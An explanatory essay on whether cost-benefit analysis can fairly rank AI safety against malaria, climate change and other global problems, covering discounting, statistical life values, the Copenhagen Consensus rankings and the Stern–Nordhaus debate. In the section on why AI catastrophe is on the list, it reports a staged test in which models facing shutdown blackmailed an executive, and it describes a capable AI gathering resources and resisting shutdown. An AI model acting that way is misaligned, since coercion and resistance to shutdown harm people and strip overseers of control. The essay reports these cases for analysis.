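# Can cost-benefit analysis fairly rank AI safety against other global problems?

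## What a cost-benefit ranking does and when it is fair

Cost-benefit analysis compares choices by expressing their costs and benefits in money. Governments use it for roads, hospitals and safety rules. Since 1993, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Some economists also use it to rank the world's problems by how much good an extra dollar does against each.

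Suppose a government or foundation has $10 billion to spend on malaria control, cutting carbon emissions, or AI safety work. AI safety work means research, testing, policy and safeguards that aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Malaria kills people every year, and researchers have measured what prevents it. Emissions do much of their harm decades later. An AI catastrophe has never happened and perhaps never will. A cost-benefit ranking puts all three on one scale, which may not treat them fairly.

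### How economists make a ranking

Economists rank specific projects rather than whole problems. They can't calculate a ratio of benefit to cost for malaria itself, but they can for a plan to hand out bed nets in one region, because the plan has a price and an effect.

1. Define the project. A health ministry gives nets to 1 million people. The nets cost $5 million, which the ministry pays at once, and they last three years.
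2. Estimate the effect, compared with what would have happened without the nets. Each person's yearly chance of dying falls by 1 in 10,000. That comes to 100 deaths averted a year, or 300 in all.
3. Price the effect. At $100,000 for each death averted, the nets bring $10 million of benefit a year.
4. Discount it. Later benefits count for less, here by 5% a year, so the three yearly benefits are worth $9.5 million, $9.1 million and $8.6 million today. Together they make $27.2 million.
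5. Divide by the cost. $27.2 million over $5 million gives a benefit-cost ratio of 5.4. Anything above 1 passes.
6. Sort the projects by their ratios and fund them from the top until the money runs out.

Nancy Stokey (2006), in *Giving Aid Effectively*, illustrates the ranking with five projects that cost $10 million each. Their benefits are $120 million, $8 million, $200 million, $30 million and $90 million, so their benefit-cost ratios are 12, 0.8, 20, 3 and 9. The project with a ratio of 0.8 is rejected because its costs exceed its benefits. A donor with $10 million funds the project with a ratio of 20, and a donor with $20 million also funds the one with a ratio of 12. Stokey, a University of Chicago economist who sat on a panel that ranked global problems this way, calls the method imperfect. She defends it because anyone who produces a ratio has to state the assumptions behind it, which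 other people can then challenge.

Governments that use cost-benefit analysis tend not to base decisions on the ranking alone. In *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, ranking options by their benefit-cost ratios is only a first step. Officials must also weigh risks, effects on different groups, and any costs and benefits they cannot express in pounds. A ratio below 1 does not automatically mean poor value, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*. This matters for AI safety because much of what people fear from AI is hard to express in pounds.

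### Where the numbers come from

Economists derive figures like the $100,000 price from what people would pay to avoid small risks, not from a judgment of what a person is worth. If 1,000 people would each pay $14,200 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The amount each person would pay is their willingness to pay, and the total is the value of a statistical life. This example uses the current American figure, given in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

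The $100,000 is Stokey's figure for a poor country. Her panel took evidence from rich countries to suggest that people value a year of life at about five times their annual income. For someone who earns $1,000 a year, that is $5,000 for each year of life, which discounted at 5% gives a total of $5,000 / 0.05 = $100,000. The American figure is 142 times as high. The gap reflects what people can afford to pay rather than how much they want to live.

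Discounting reflects the fact that money can earn interest. At 5%, $100 today grows to about $116 in three years, so a promise of $100 in three years is worth only about $86 now. Over short periods, the choice of rate makes little difference. Stokey takes a project that costs $100 and returns $100 a year for five years. Its benefit-cost ratio is 5 with no discounting, 4.7 at a rate of 2% and 4.3 at 5%. If the same benefits come a century later, the ratio is still 5 with no discounting, but roughly 0.6 at 2% and a few hundredths at 5%, so the discount rate alone determines whether the project looks excellent or hopeless. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly because they disagree about how much the welfare of later people should count.

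Most projects can also fail. Suppose there is a 1-in-5 chance that the local mosquitoes resist the insecticide and the nets do nothing. Analysts then calculate the expected value by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results: 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 0 = 240 deaths averted. This lowers the ratio to 4.4.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $10 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance that AI ends humanity this year by 0.001 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the work averts 80,000 expected deaths. It would never save exactly 80,000 people, because the catastrophe either kills everyone or does not happen. Ranking by expected value still treats the programme as equal to one that is certain to save 80,000 people. Some find that strange, but the alternative is to value a small chance of saving everyone at less than the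 probability multiplied by the number of lives, which requires deciding how much less.

Public arguments often overlook the difference between average and marginal returns. A budget-holder needs the marginal return, which is what the next dollar will do, rather than the average return on all the dollars so far. Suppose the ministry spends a second $5 million on nets for regions with less malaria and averts 60 deaths there instead of 300. With the original assumptions, the average ratio over the whole $10 million is 3.3, but the ratio for the second $5 million is only 1.1, and the ratio for a third round might well fall below 1. The same distinction matters for AI safety. A small early grant may have done a great deal of good while the next $10 billion does less because there are too few trained researchers, or the early money may have built the field that lets later money work.

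### Why AI catastrophe is on the list

Here, AI catastrophe means AI causing billions of deaths, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, argues in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), that this could happen without malice. A very capable system might pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and do so competently enough that correction comes too late. Gathering resources and resisting shutdown would help it with almost any goal. Leigh points to a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model, given information that an executive planned to shut it down, threatened to expose the executive's affair. Most other leading models produced blackmail most of the time in the same scenario. This staged test is evidence that models can behave this way, but weak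 evidence of how often they would do so outside a test or how much harm would follow. Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from zero to 20% and above.

Governments have begun to act on the concern. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the panel behind *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control among its research priorities. Fear of catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda when the American and Chinese presidents prepared to meet in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders disagreed on the remedy, with Xi urging safeguards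 and Trump resisting curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their governments still set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These steps don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but they do mean that a ranking of global problems can no longer leave AI out on the grounds that only a few enthusiasts worry about it.

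Economists point to four features of an AI catastrophe that may make cost-benefit analysis unreliable. First, the losses may have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes grow rarer only slowly as they grow worse, so cases nobody has ever seen can dominate the average. Second, the probability is deeply uncertain. Insurers know that about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, but AI experts disagree on both the odds of a catastrophe and the model for estimating them. Third, discounting shrinks distant losses almost to nothing. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, at 5% a year one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Finally, the harm is irreversible, because extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, as a country can after a war.

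### A test of fairness

A ranking can be arithmetically correct and still favour one problem because of the choices analysts made in calculating it. It is fair to AI safety and competing problems if analysts use the same price per life, count the same people, apply the same discount rate and require the same standard of evidence for all of them, and if their method can account for the loss at stake.

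Using different prices per life for different programmes can reverse their ranking. At $100,000 a life, the invented AI programme averts deaths valued at $8 billion for $10 billion, a ratio of 0.8, against 5.4 for the first round of nets. At the American price, the ratios are 114 and 773, so the nets score about seven times as high at either price. But an analyst might use the American price for AI, because the research happens in California, and the local price for the nets. Each figure would be defensible on its own, but together they would put AI ahead, at 114 against 5.4.

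Whose lives count is a political choice as much as an economic one. The UK government defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents. Read literally, that rule excludes deaths averted by nets in Malawi and counts fewer than 1 in 100 of the lives protected by a programme that prevents human extinction. US practice is disputed. The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, advised the US government to report domestic benefits whenever it reports global ones. A national ranking and a global ranking can both be fair, as long as each counts the same population when valuing the nets and the AI programme.

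There are good reasons for some discount rates to differ. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3% for ordinary projects over the first 30 years in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the UK Treasury commissioned. For what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommended 1.5%, because these projects bring their benefits when society is in trouble and needs them most. At 3%, a benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today. At 1.5%, it is worth $64. The government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). A lower rate for protection against disaster is fair so long as every problem with that character gets it, so it would be unfair to apply it to AI safety but not to pandemic preparedness.

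Freeman and Groom also think a standard discount rate doesn't suit every problem, and they recommend other economic methods where it doesn't. Beyond about 125 years, and for projects large enough to change the growth of the whole economy, they want an explicit analysis of welfare. For irreversible outcomes, such as extinction, they think analysts would do better to use real options, a technique that puts a value on keeping a choice open.

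The method in the invented example fails to capture the loss because it counts only deaths among people now alive. It would rate the extinction of 8 billion people as exactly eight times as bad as a disaster that killed 1 billion and left the rest to rebuild. A permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would score zero. Analysts can fix this by adding a value for future generations or for human self-government, but people disagree about those values far more than about the price of a bed net.

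Holding every problem to the same standard of evidence can also make a ranking unfair. Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages and not others and comparing deaths, but they can't run such a trial on human extinction. If analysts require trial results for everything, AI safety scores nothing, and so does every other danger without a precedent, however large. If they accept an expert's guess for AI but require trials for malaria, the ranking favors whichever field has experts who make the boldest guesses. A more workable standard is for analysts to state every estimate openly, explain what it is based on, and show how the result changes when the estimate does.

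The UK government requires something close to this, called switching values, which are the points at which a changed assumption turns a good project into a bad one. For the invented AI programme, at $100,000 a life, that point is a cut of 0.00125 percentage points in the chance of extinction. To match the first round of nets, the cut would have to be about 0.0068 percentage points. A budget-holder can use these figures to see what they would have to believe to fund the programme. The figures don't show whether $10 billion of research and testing would achieve such a cut, and no trial will settle that.

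## The Copenhagen Consensus: ranking world problems by benefit per dollar

The best-known attempt to rank the world's problems this way is the Copenhagen Consensus, a series of exercises that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg began in 2004. Stokey sat on the first panel. Lomborg was then running Denmark's Environmental Assessment Institute and was already controversial for *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, in which he accused environmentalists of overstating their case. He now heads a think tank, the Copenhagen Consensus Center.

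None of the exercises appears to have considered AI catastrophe. Several considered climate change, which is the closest thing to a precedent. Its worst outcomes are improbable, much of its harm would fall on people not yet born, and economists had to compare it with malaria and malnutrition.

### How the 2004 panel worked

Lomborg asked what the world should do first with an extra $50 billion. The panel started from a long list of problems that the UN and its agencies had identified, and cut it to ten: civil conflict, climate change, communicable disease, education, financial stability, governance, hunger, migration, trade and water. For each, specialists wrote a "challenge paper" that proposed projects and estimated their costs and benefits. Two other researchers then criticised each paper.

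Eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, met in Copenhagen for five days to question the authors. Each economist ranked the proposals separately, and the median of the eight rankings became the panel's ranking. A proposal was included only if at least five of the eight had ranked it, according to The Economist, which co-sponsored the event and had a correspondent in the closed sessions. Of the 38 proposals, 17 qualified. The panel thought it knew too little to judge the other 21, which included every proposal on education, civil conflict and financial stability.

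The panel ranked HIV/AIDS first. The official announcement, Copenhagen Consensus' *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts' List* (2004), put the cost of preventing about 28 million cases by 2010 at $27 billion, and the benefits at almost forty times that. The panel gave another $12 billion to vitamins and minerals for malnourished people and $13 billion to malaria control. It also recommended freer trade, which would cost very little. These sums add up to slightly more than $50 billion, so nothing was left for the other 13 projects. The three climate proposals came 15th, 16th and 17th, and the panel rated all of them "bad", meaning it thought their costs exceeded their benefits.

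### What Cline proposed

William Cline of the Center for Global Development, who wrote the climate paper, had reached the opposite conclusion. In his chapter of Lomborg's *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2004), Cline looked 300 years ahead, because it takes about that long for the deep ocean to start reversing the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air. He changed several assumptions in the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, then used it to test three strategies.

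- **An optimal carbon tax.** Every country would tax carbon, at $170 a ton in 2005, about $600 in 2100 and $1,300 in 2200. Warming by 2300 would be 5.4°C instead of 7.3°C. The benefits came to $271 trillion and the costs to $128 trillion, a ratio of 2.1.
- **The Kyoto Protocol.** Industrial countries would cut their emissions to 5% below the 1990 level and hold them there, while developing countries faced no limit. The ratio was 1.77 for the world but only 0.58 for the industrial countries, which would pay the whole cost and get a third of the benefit.
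- **A value-at-risk tax.** Governments would set the tax high enough to protect against an outcome much worse than the expected one.

Banks use value at risk to estimate a loss they are very unlikely to exceed. Cline applied the idea to the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. His central case assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2.9°C. A 2001 study had put the 90% confidence range at 1.0°C to 9.3°C, which left about a 5% chance of more than 9.3°C. So Cline asked what it would be worth paying if 9.3°C were the true figure. The panel ranked this strategy last. It was the most expensive of the three, at $458 trillion by one reader's count, and the most like AI safety work, since most of the case for it rested on an outcome that probably wouldn't happen.

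Cline's model also included the cost of a catastrophe. Nordhaus and a co-author had surveyed climate scientists and economists, and used the answers to set the chance of catastrophe at 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C. They put the loss at 22% of national income in the United States and 44% in Europe and India. At 6°C of warming, they calculated, Americans would be willing to pay about 2.5% of their income to avoid the risk, and Europeans and Indians 10.8%. Cline called the attempt heroic, but thought it came closer to what the public feared than the usual central estimates. An economist could use a survey of AI experts in the same way. But a country that loses 44% of its income still exists and can recover, so the climate figures don't settle how to price extinction.

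Most of Cline's case depended on his discount rate. He set pure time preference (ρ) at zero, so that a person's welfare counted equally whenever that person lived. He still discounted for growth, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. With income per person growing at about 1% a year and risk aversion (η) at 1.5, this gave a rate of about 1.5%. Cline argued that ordinary rates create a strong bias against preventing slow-moving problems, since the costs come early and the benefits come late. Robert Mendelsohn of Yale, one of the paper's two critics, thought this was circular, because Cline couldn't reject a high rate on the grounds that it makes distant damage look small.

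### Why climate came last

Kåre Fog, a critic of Lomborg, wrote in *Copenhagen Consensus* (2009) that the panel's own discount rate was "around 5%". The panel doesn't seem to have published a figure, but Fog's is plausible. Stokey's account of how the panel priced a life uses 5%. The Economist reported that Cline's rate was far below those in the other papers and that the panel allowed for the difference as best it could. Avoiding $100 of damage in 200 years is worth about $5 today at a rate of 1.5%, but about half a cent at 5%.

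A high discount rate reduced the value-at-risk tax especially sharply, because the ocean warms slowly and takes longer to catch up when the climate is more sensitive. On the emissions path Cline used to illustrate this, warming reaches 2.9°C in 2125 in the central case, but doesn't reach 9.3°C until 2285 in the bad case.

The panel also defended its verdict by arguing that global warming wasn't urgent enough to justify such large costs straight away, though all eight members agreed it was real. They preferred Mendelsohn's proposed tax of about $2 a ton, which governments could raise as they learned more about the danger and the technology. Cline's optimal plan started at around $150 a ton. The Economist's correspondent rejected the suspicion that Lomborg had rigged the result. Cline supported Kyoto and wanted to go further, and a youth forum that heard the same evidence put climate change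 ninth out of ten.

Starting small and learning is good advice when a late start costs only money. It is weaker advice when the harm is irreversible, and weaker still when the danger may come with little warning.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, then director of Columbia University's Earth Institute, thought the panel had contradicted its own evidence. In *Seeking a global solution*, he pointed out that Cline and both of his critics had supported early limits on carbon that would tighten over time. The panel also liked this gradual approach but couldn't rank it because nobody had worked it out in detail. Sachs argued that with more time, the headline might have been that the panel supported a carbon tax. Thomas Schelling, a panel member, later said he thought it was misleading to have put climate change last and that he would have ranked a more modest proposal higher.

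Sachs also objected to the budget. Spread over five years, $50 billion was about 0.03% of rich countries' yearly income, and he thought such a small sum was bound to favour cheap, narrow projects over large ones. The Australian economist John Quiggin estimated that a full response to climate change would cost about $300 billion a year, so Lomborg's whole budget would have paid for two months of it. Lomborg replied that a larger budget would not change the order of the list.

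Lomborg was right about the order, but the order matters less when the budget is larger. A project has to rank above nearly all the others to get part of a $50 billion budget. If there were enough money for everything worth doing, it would only need benefits greater than its costs, and whether the carbon tax met that standard depended largely on the discount rate.

The panel ranked a package of basic health services 13th, and the paper on disease had put its ratio at 3.9. If the panel had accepted Cline's ratio of 2.1 in full, the carbon tax would probably have come 14th. That is much better than "bad", but the tax would still have received no money. Applying Cline's low discount rate to every project would not have raised the tax's rank much either, because it would also have raised the value of saving a child who then lives another sixty years.

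John Quiggin (2005), in *Copenhagen review*, made a different complaint about the budget, arguing that governments would not pay for emissions cuts out of foreign aid. The costs would be spread across the whole economy, so spending a dollar less on climate policy would not free up a dollar for AIDS. In his view, Lomborg had treated climate change as an aid project to make it compete with other aid projects. The same objection would apply to AI safety. Most of the money for testing AI models could come from AI companies or from science and defence budgets, and malaria programmes would not get it if the testing stopped.

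Quiggin also thought Lomborg had chosen like-minded panellists. The panel did not include economists such as Amartya Sen and Joseph Stiglitz, who had written far more about development. In an earlier post, *Copenhagen Consensus* (2004), he noted that the panel had split health, hunger and sanitation into ten of the 17 ranked items, which made it almost certain that health would fill the top of the list. Yet he praised the challenge papers and thought the panellists had approached the work fairly. He was sure their like-mindedness had helped them reach a consensus, so the agreement of all eight is weaker evidence of what economists in general would have concluded.

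### How a different question changed the answer

Lomborg repeated the exercise in 2008, and climate did badly again. Gary Yohe, Richard Tol and their co-authors wrote the climate paper, and their plan to rely only on emissions cuts failed the cost-benefit test. In *It's not about us* (Lomborg and Yohe, 2008), Yohe explained that the plan was badly designed because it assumed that only rich countries would limit emissions before 2100. Benefits rose well above costs if China and India joined earlier, if more of the cuts came later in the century, or if the calculation allowed for uncertainty about future emissions.

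A mixed plan of emissions cuts, energy research and help for health services in a warmer world had a benefit-cost ratio of 2.7. The panel also ranked this plan at the bottom. It ranked energy research alone 14th, which another economist thought might return 11 times its cost. Yohe and his co-authors disagreed, because companies have little reason to adopt clean technology if emitting carbon is free.

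Some critics also said that the 2008 exercise discounted climate benefits more heavily than the benefits of other projects. If so, it broke a basic condition of a fair ranking, which is to use the same discount rate for every problem. Tol published his own criticism in *The Inappropriate Treatment of Climate Change in Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2010).

In 2009 Lomborg's centre asked five economists, four of whom had sat on the 2004 panel, how the world should spend up to $250 billion a year for ten years on climate change. They ranked research into marine cloud whitening first, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate*. Cloud whitening is meant to make clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. Energy research came second, and research into putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere came third. Global carbon taxes took the last three places.

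The panel recommended this research partly in case warming turned out catastrophically worse than expected. Cutting emissions would then work too slowly, while cooling the planet directly might work fast enough. The panel also wanted the research done soon, so that people would learn the technology's risks and limits before they needed it. People make a similar argument for AI safety research, which is also cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. But the 2009 panel compared climate projects only with one another, so its ranking doesn't show that cloud research would have ranked above malaria control.

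By 2012 the centre had dealt with one weakness of the first exercise, in which authors could choose their own discount rates. Lomborg explains in *Introduction*, his opening chapter to the 2012 results, that every author had to use discount rates of both 6% and 3%, and value a year of healthy life at both $1,000 and $5,000. This makes it much easier to see whether a project's rank depends on one of these assumptions.

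The 2012 exercise also included an estimate for preventing wars, which the 2004 panel had been unable to rank. The researcher J. Paul Dunne estimated that spending $56 billion over four years on early warning, peacekeeping, sanctions and aid would bring at least $606 billion in benefits, a ratio of about 11. His estimate is open to dispute because wars have many causes and nobody can run a controlled trial of preventing one, but it allows a comparison between preventing conflict and fighting disease by benefit per dollar.

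### What an 8% discount rate does

The most recent large exercise came out in 2023, halfway through the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which run from 2016 to 2030. The centre's researchers examined more than 100 policies and chose twelve, including tuberculosis treatment, malaria nets, better teaching, childhood vaccines and agricultural research. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Best Things First* (2023) estimates that the twelve would cost $35 billion a year, save 4.2 million lives a year and make the world's poor $1.1 trillion richer. Each dollar would return $52, counting another $6 billion a year in non-cash costs.

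The researchers valued lives according to each country's wealth. They put the total benefit at $2.1 trillion a year, of which the 4.2 million lives account for about $1 trillion, or roughly $240,000 each. This is more than twice the $100,000 that the 2004 panel preferred, but only about a sixtieth of the American figure.

They discounted future benefits by 8% a year, the highest of the rates used in these exercises. The table shows what $100 of future benefit is worth today at each rate.

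| Discount rate | Who used it | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Cline, 2004 | $86 | $64 | $22.56 |
| 3% | 2012 authors, lower rate | $74 | $41 | $5.20 |
| 5% | 2004 panel, according to Fog | $61 | $23 | $0.76 |
| 6% | 2012 authors, main rate | $56 | $17 | $0.29 |
| 8% | 2023 researchers | $46 | $10 | $0.05 |

At a discount rate of 8%, a benefit loses about half its value in ten years, nine-tenths in thirty, and almost everything in a hundred. Some slow projects can still be worthwhile, such as agricultural research, which had a benefit-cost ratio of 33 over 35 years. But if a policy brings the same benefit every year forever, the first 30 years account for 90% of its value at 8%, and everything after the first century accounts for about 0.05%, compared with 23% at Cline's rate. A researcher who used 8% would therefore find that losing all future benefits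 forever was only slightly worse than losing them for a generation.

### Where AI safety would have come

Neither the ten challenges of 2004 nor the twelve policies of 2023 include an extinction risk, and Lomborg doesn't appear to have published a view on AI catastrophe. He comes closest in *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat*, an essay that disputes that climate change threatens humanity's existence and argues for cost-effective measures instead. His view of AI can't be inferred from this, because someone can think that warming won't end humanity and still worry that AI might.

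The choice of candidates would therefore have excluded AI safety before anyone calculated a ratio. The 2004 candidates came from problems that UN bodies already worked on, and the 2023 candidates came from goals that governments had agreed in 2015, which are mostly about poverty, health and education. Neither method is unreasonable for ranking development projects, but the centre sometimes claims more than that. Its page for the 2023 book calls the twelve policies "likely the best thing the world can do this decade", though they were compared only with other development projects. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh said he wanted economists to pay more attention to extinction risk, which suggests that Lomborg isn't the only one to leave it out.

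If AI safety had been a candidate, the discount rate would have mattered less than the climate case suggests, as long as the danger was near. The invented programme, which spends $10 billion to cut the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, would avert 80,000 expected deaths, worth about $19 billion at the 2023 price. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen this year, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.9. With an 8% discount rate, the ratio falls to 0.9 for a catastrophe ten years away and 0.2 for one thirty years away.

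To match the 2023 average of 52, the $10 billion would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points if the danger is ten years away, and by about 0.27 points if it is thirty years away. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent might find either cut believable. If the danger is a century away, the cut would have to be about 60 points, and most people who worry about AI put the entire risk lower than that. With an 8% discount rate, the ranking therefore depends heavily on when the catastrophe would come, and experts disagree about that too. These figures count only the 8 billion people alive today.

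The budget would have been less of an obstacle for AI safety research than it was for Cline's strategies, which cost trillions of dollars. Spending $10 billion on the research would have left $40 billion of the 2004 budget. A proposal to slow AI development across the whole economy would be more like Cline's carbon tax.

Evidence would have been the hardest part. At least five of the eight panellists in 2004 would have had to feel able to rank AI safety. They had declined to rank education, about which economists knew far more, so they would probably have left AI safety off the list too. That would have been fairer than ranking it last, because the panel would have been admitting ignorance rather than claiming that the costs exceed the benefits. But an unranked project gets no money, and newspapers report the list rather than what the panel left out. A calculation isn't always enough to get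 a project ranked either. The 2004 panel had a paper on the costs and benefits of reducing civil war, and still left conflict off its list. For AI, somebody would have to estimate how much a given sum of money lowers the chance of catastrophe, and defend the estimate to economists who are used to seeing evidence from trials.

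## Stern against Nordhaus: how the discount rate sets the value of a distant catastrophe

Two years after Cline lost his argument in Copenhagen, Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, made a similar one in a review for the British government. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose model Cline had adapted, thought governments should start gently and do more later. The two disagreed more about how to discount than about the climate. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) names pure time preference (ρ) and risk aversion (η) as key reasons their policies differed so much.

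### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually calculate a discount rate for public policy with the Ramsey formula, which combines two reasons to value a future dollar less than a present one. Society may care less about welfare that comes later, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them.

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

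Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 2. An extra dollar then does about 4% less good next year than this year. If society also gives next year's welfare 1.5% less weight, the discount rate, which is the share of its value the dollar loses in a year, is about 5.5%.

The same reasoning works over longer periods. At consumption c, an extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to c^(−η). After t years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gt), so an extra dollar then does e^(−ηgt) times as much good as one today. Multiplying by e^(−ρt) for pure time preference gives e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), the discount factor for a rate of ρ + ηg.

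Ramsey thought ρ should be zero, but the formula works with any value, and economists have to justify the ones they choose.

### Ethics or markets

Stern set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3% a year. His discount rate was therefore 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. Nordhaus, in *A Question of Balance* (2008), set ρ at 1.5% and η at 2. With growth of about 2%, his rate was 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%.

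Stern chose his ρ on ethical grounds. He thought a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person is born, so the only good reason to give later welfare less weight is that nobody may be left to enjoy it. The 0.1% is his allowance for the yearly chance of human extinction, which implies a chance of about 9.5% over a century. According to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), Stern concluded that pure time preference was ethically indefensible in irreversible decisions that take a lot of wealth from future people.

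Nordhaus chose ρ and η so that his model would roughly reproduce the market return on capital. At his rate of 5.5%, a dollar invested today grows to about $211 in a century. At Stern's 1.4%, it grows to only about $4, so Stern would approve a climate project that turned a dollar today into $5 of avoided damage in 100 years. Nordhaus could answer that investing the dollar elsewhere would leave our descendants much better off.

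Nordhaus's argument for discounting at market returns only works if somebody invests the money not spent on prevention for a century and then gives it to the people alive at that time, and no government can promise that. Market returns also reflect people saving for their own retirement and their own children, and people born in 2100 have no say in them. The argument is weaker still when the danger is extinction, because a large fund might at least partly compensate our descendants for a hotter planet, but it would be useless if we had no descendants.

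Much of the argument was about ρ, though it accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's ρ, he would still have discounted at 4.1%. Someone could count every generation equally, apart from the chance of extinction, and still reach 5.5% by setting η at 2.7. On that view, future people matter just as much but will be richer, so poorer people today shouldn't sacrifice much for them.

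The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta largely accepted Stern's ρ but thought an η of 1 was too low. He pointed out that in a simple economy where capital earns 4% a year, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income for future generations. Nobody saves that much, and hardly anyone thinks people should. Raising η to 2 halves the figure, which is still far above what people save. So critics could accept Stern's ethics and still have a good case against his choice of η.

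The policies differed as much as the rates. Stern wanted governments to hold greenhouse gases to between 450 and 550 parts per million, which he thought would cost about 1% of world income a year. He put the damage from doing nothing at 5% or more of world income every year, forever. Nordhaus proposed a carbon tax that started at around $30 per ton of carbon and rose over the century. Stern estimated the damage from an extra ton of carbon at about $310. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, the best tax rose roughly tenfold.

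### Distant losses and near ones

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $1 trillion of wealth in 100 years. At Stern's rate, preventing it is worth about $249 billion today. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth about $4.7 billion, or one fifty-third as much. A $50 billion programme that prevented the catastrophe would therefore be worth funding at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's.

If the same loss came in 10 years, it would be worth about $870 billion today at Stern's rate and $585 billion at Nordhaus's. If it came in 20 years, the figures would be $757 billion and $343 billion. Discounting therefore dominates the ranking of climate policies but matters far less for an AI catastrophe that people expect within a decade or two, though the choice of rate can still decide a close case.

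With each life valued at about $240,000, the hypothetical $10 billion AI programme passes a cost-benefit test for a catastrophe up to 12 years away at Nordhaus's discount rate, and up to 47 years away at Stern's.

Even these figures exaggerate the disagreement, because they treat a death like a loss of money. An extra dollar does less for people as they get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't. HM Treasury therefore had officials discount effects on health and life at 1.5% rather than 3.5%, leaving out the allowance for growing wealth. Freeman and Groom instead recommend pricing health in money, raising that price as incomes rise, and then applying the ordinary rate, which gives nearly the same answer.

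If an analyst leaves out ηg, the discount rate is just ρ. The deaths of 8 billion people in 100 years then count as 7.2 billion deaths today with Stern's ρ and 1.8 billion with Nordhaus's, so Stern's figure is four times Nordhaus's instead of 53 times. The same correction helps the AI programme in a ranking that uses an 8% discount rate. For a catastrophe 30 years away, letting the price of a life rise by 2% a year raises the programme's benefit-cost ratio from 0.2 to about 0.35, which is still below the 1 it needs to break even.

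Counting future generations makes the discount rate important again, even for a catastrophe that is close. Suppose humanity dies out in ten years, and every later year would otherwise have held as much welfare as this one. The lost future is worth about 990 years of present welfare with Stern's ρ and about 57 with Nordhaus's. The values differ so much because most of the people who would never live would have been born long after the extinction, and Nordhaus's higher ρ discounts their welfare more heavily.

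### When extinction is the reason to discount

If Stern's ρ is the yearly chance of extinction, and AI makes extinction more likely, then ρ should go up and the future should count for less. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

In their model, each year there is a fixed chance M that humanity dies out and a fixed chance m that any one person dies of something else. People have no other reason to be impatient. Someone who cares only about themselves discounts at roughly M + m, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else.

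By contrast, parents who care as much about their descendants as about themselves discount at roughly M + m − b, where b is the birth rate, because births make up for deaths in the family. If births exactly replace deaths, only M is left, since having children protects a family line against one person's death but not against the end of the species. Growiec and Prettner get the same long-run result for a government that maximises the welfare of the whole population.

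Suppose AI permanently raises M, the annual risk of extinction, from 0.1% to 1%. In a stable population, welfare 50 years from now would then count for 61% of its full value instead of 95%, so a sea wall that will protect people in 50 years would lose more than a third of its value. That seems right, because those people would be less likely to exist.

It doesn't follow that AI safety work loses value too, because the model includes no spending on prevention and M stays the same whatever anyone does. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their reasoning fails if people believe a particular measure would lower the risk. They call this the only exception, but it covers any AI safety programme that a government would have reason to fund.

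To see the effect of allowing for prevention, assume a stable population, equal welfare in every year, and no discounting except for the risk of extinction. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. If AI raises the risk to 1% a year for 20 years, after which the danger passes, the expected future falls to 836 years. A programme that halves the risk during those 20 years adds 88 years. If AI had raised the risk to 2% a year, halving it would have added 152 years. Prevention therefore becomes more valuable as the danger grows, not less valuable as the paradox implies.

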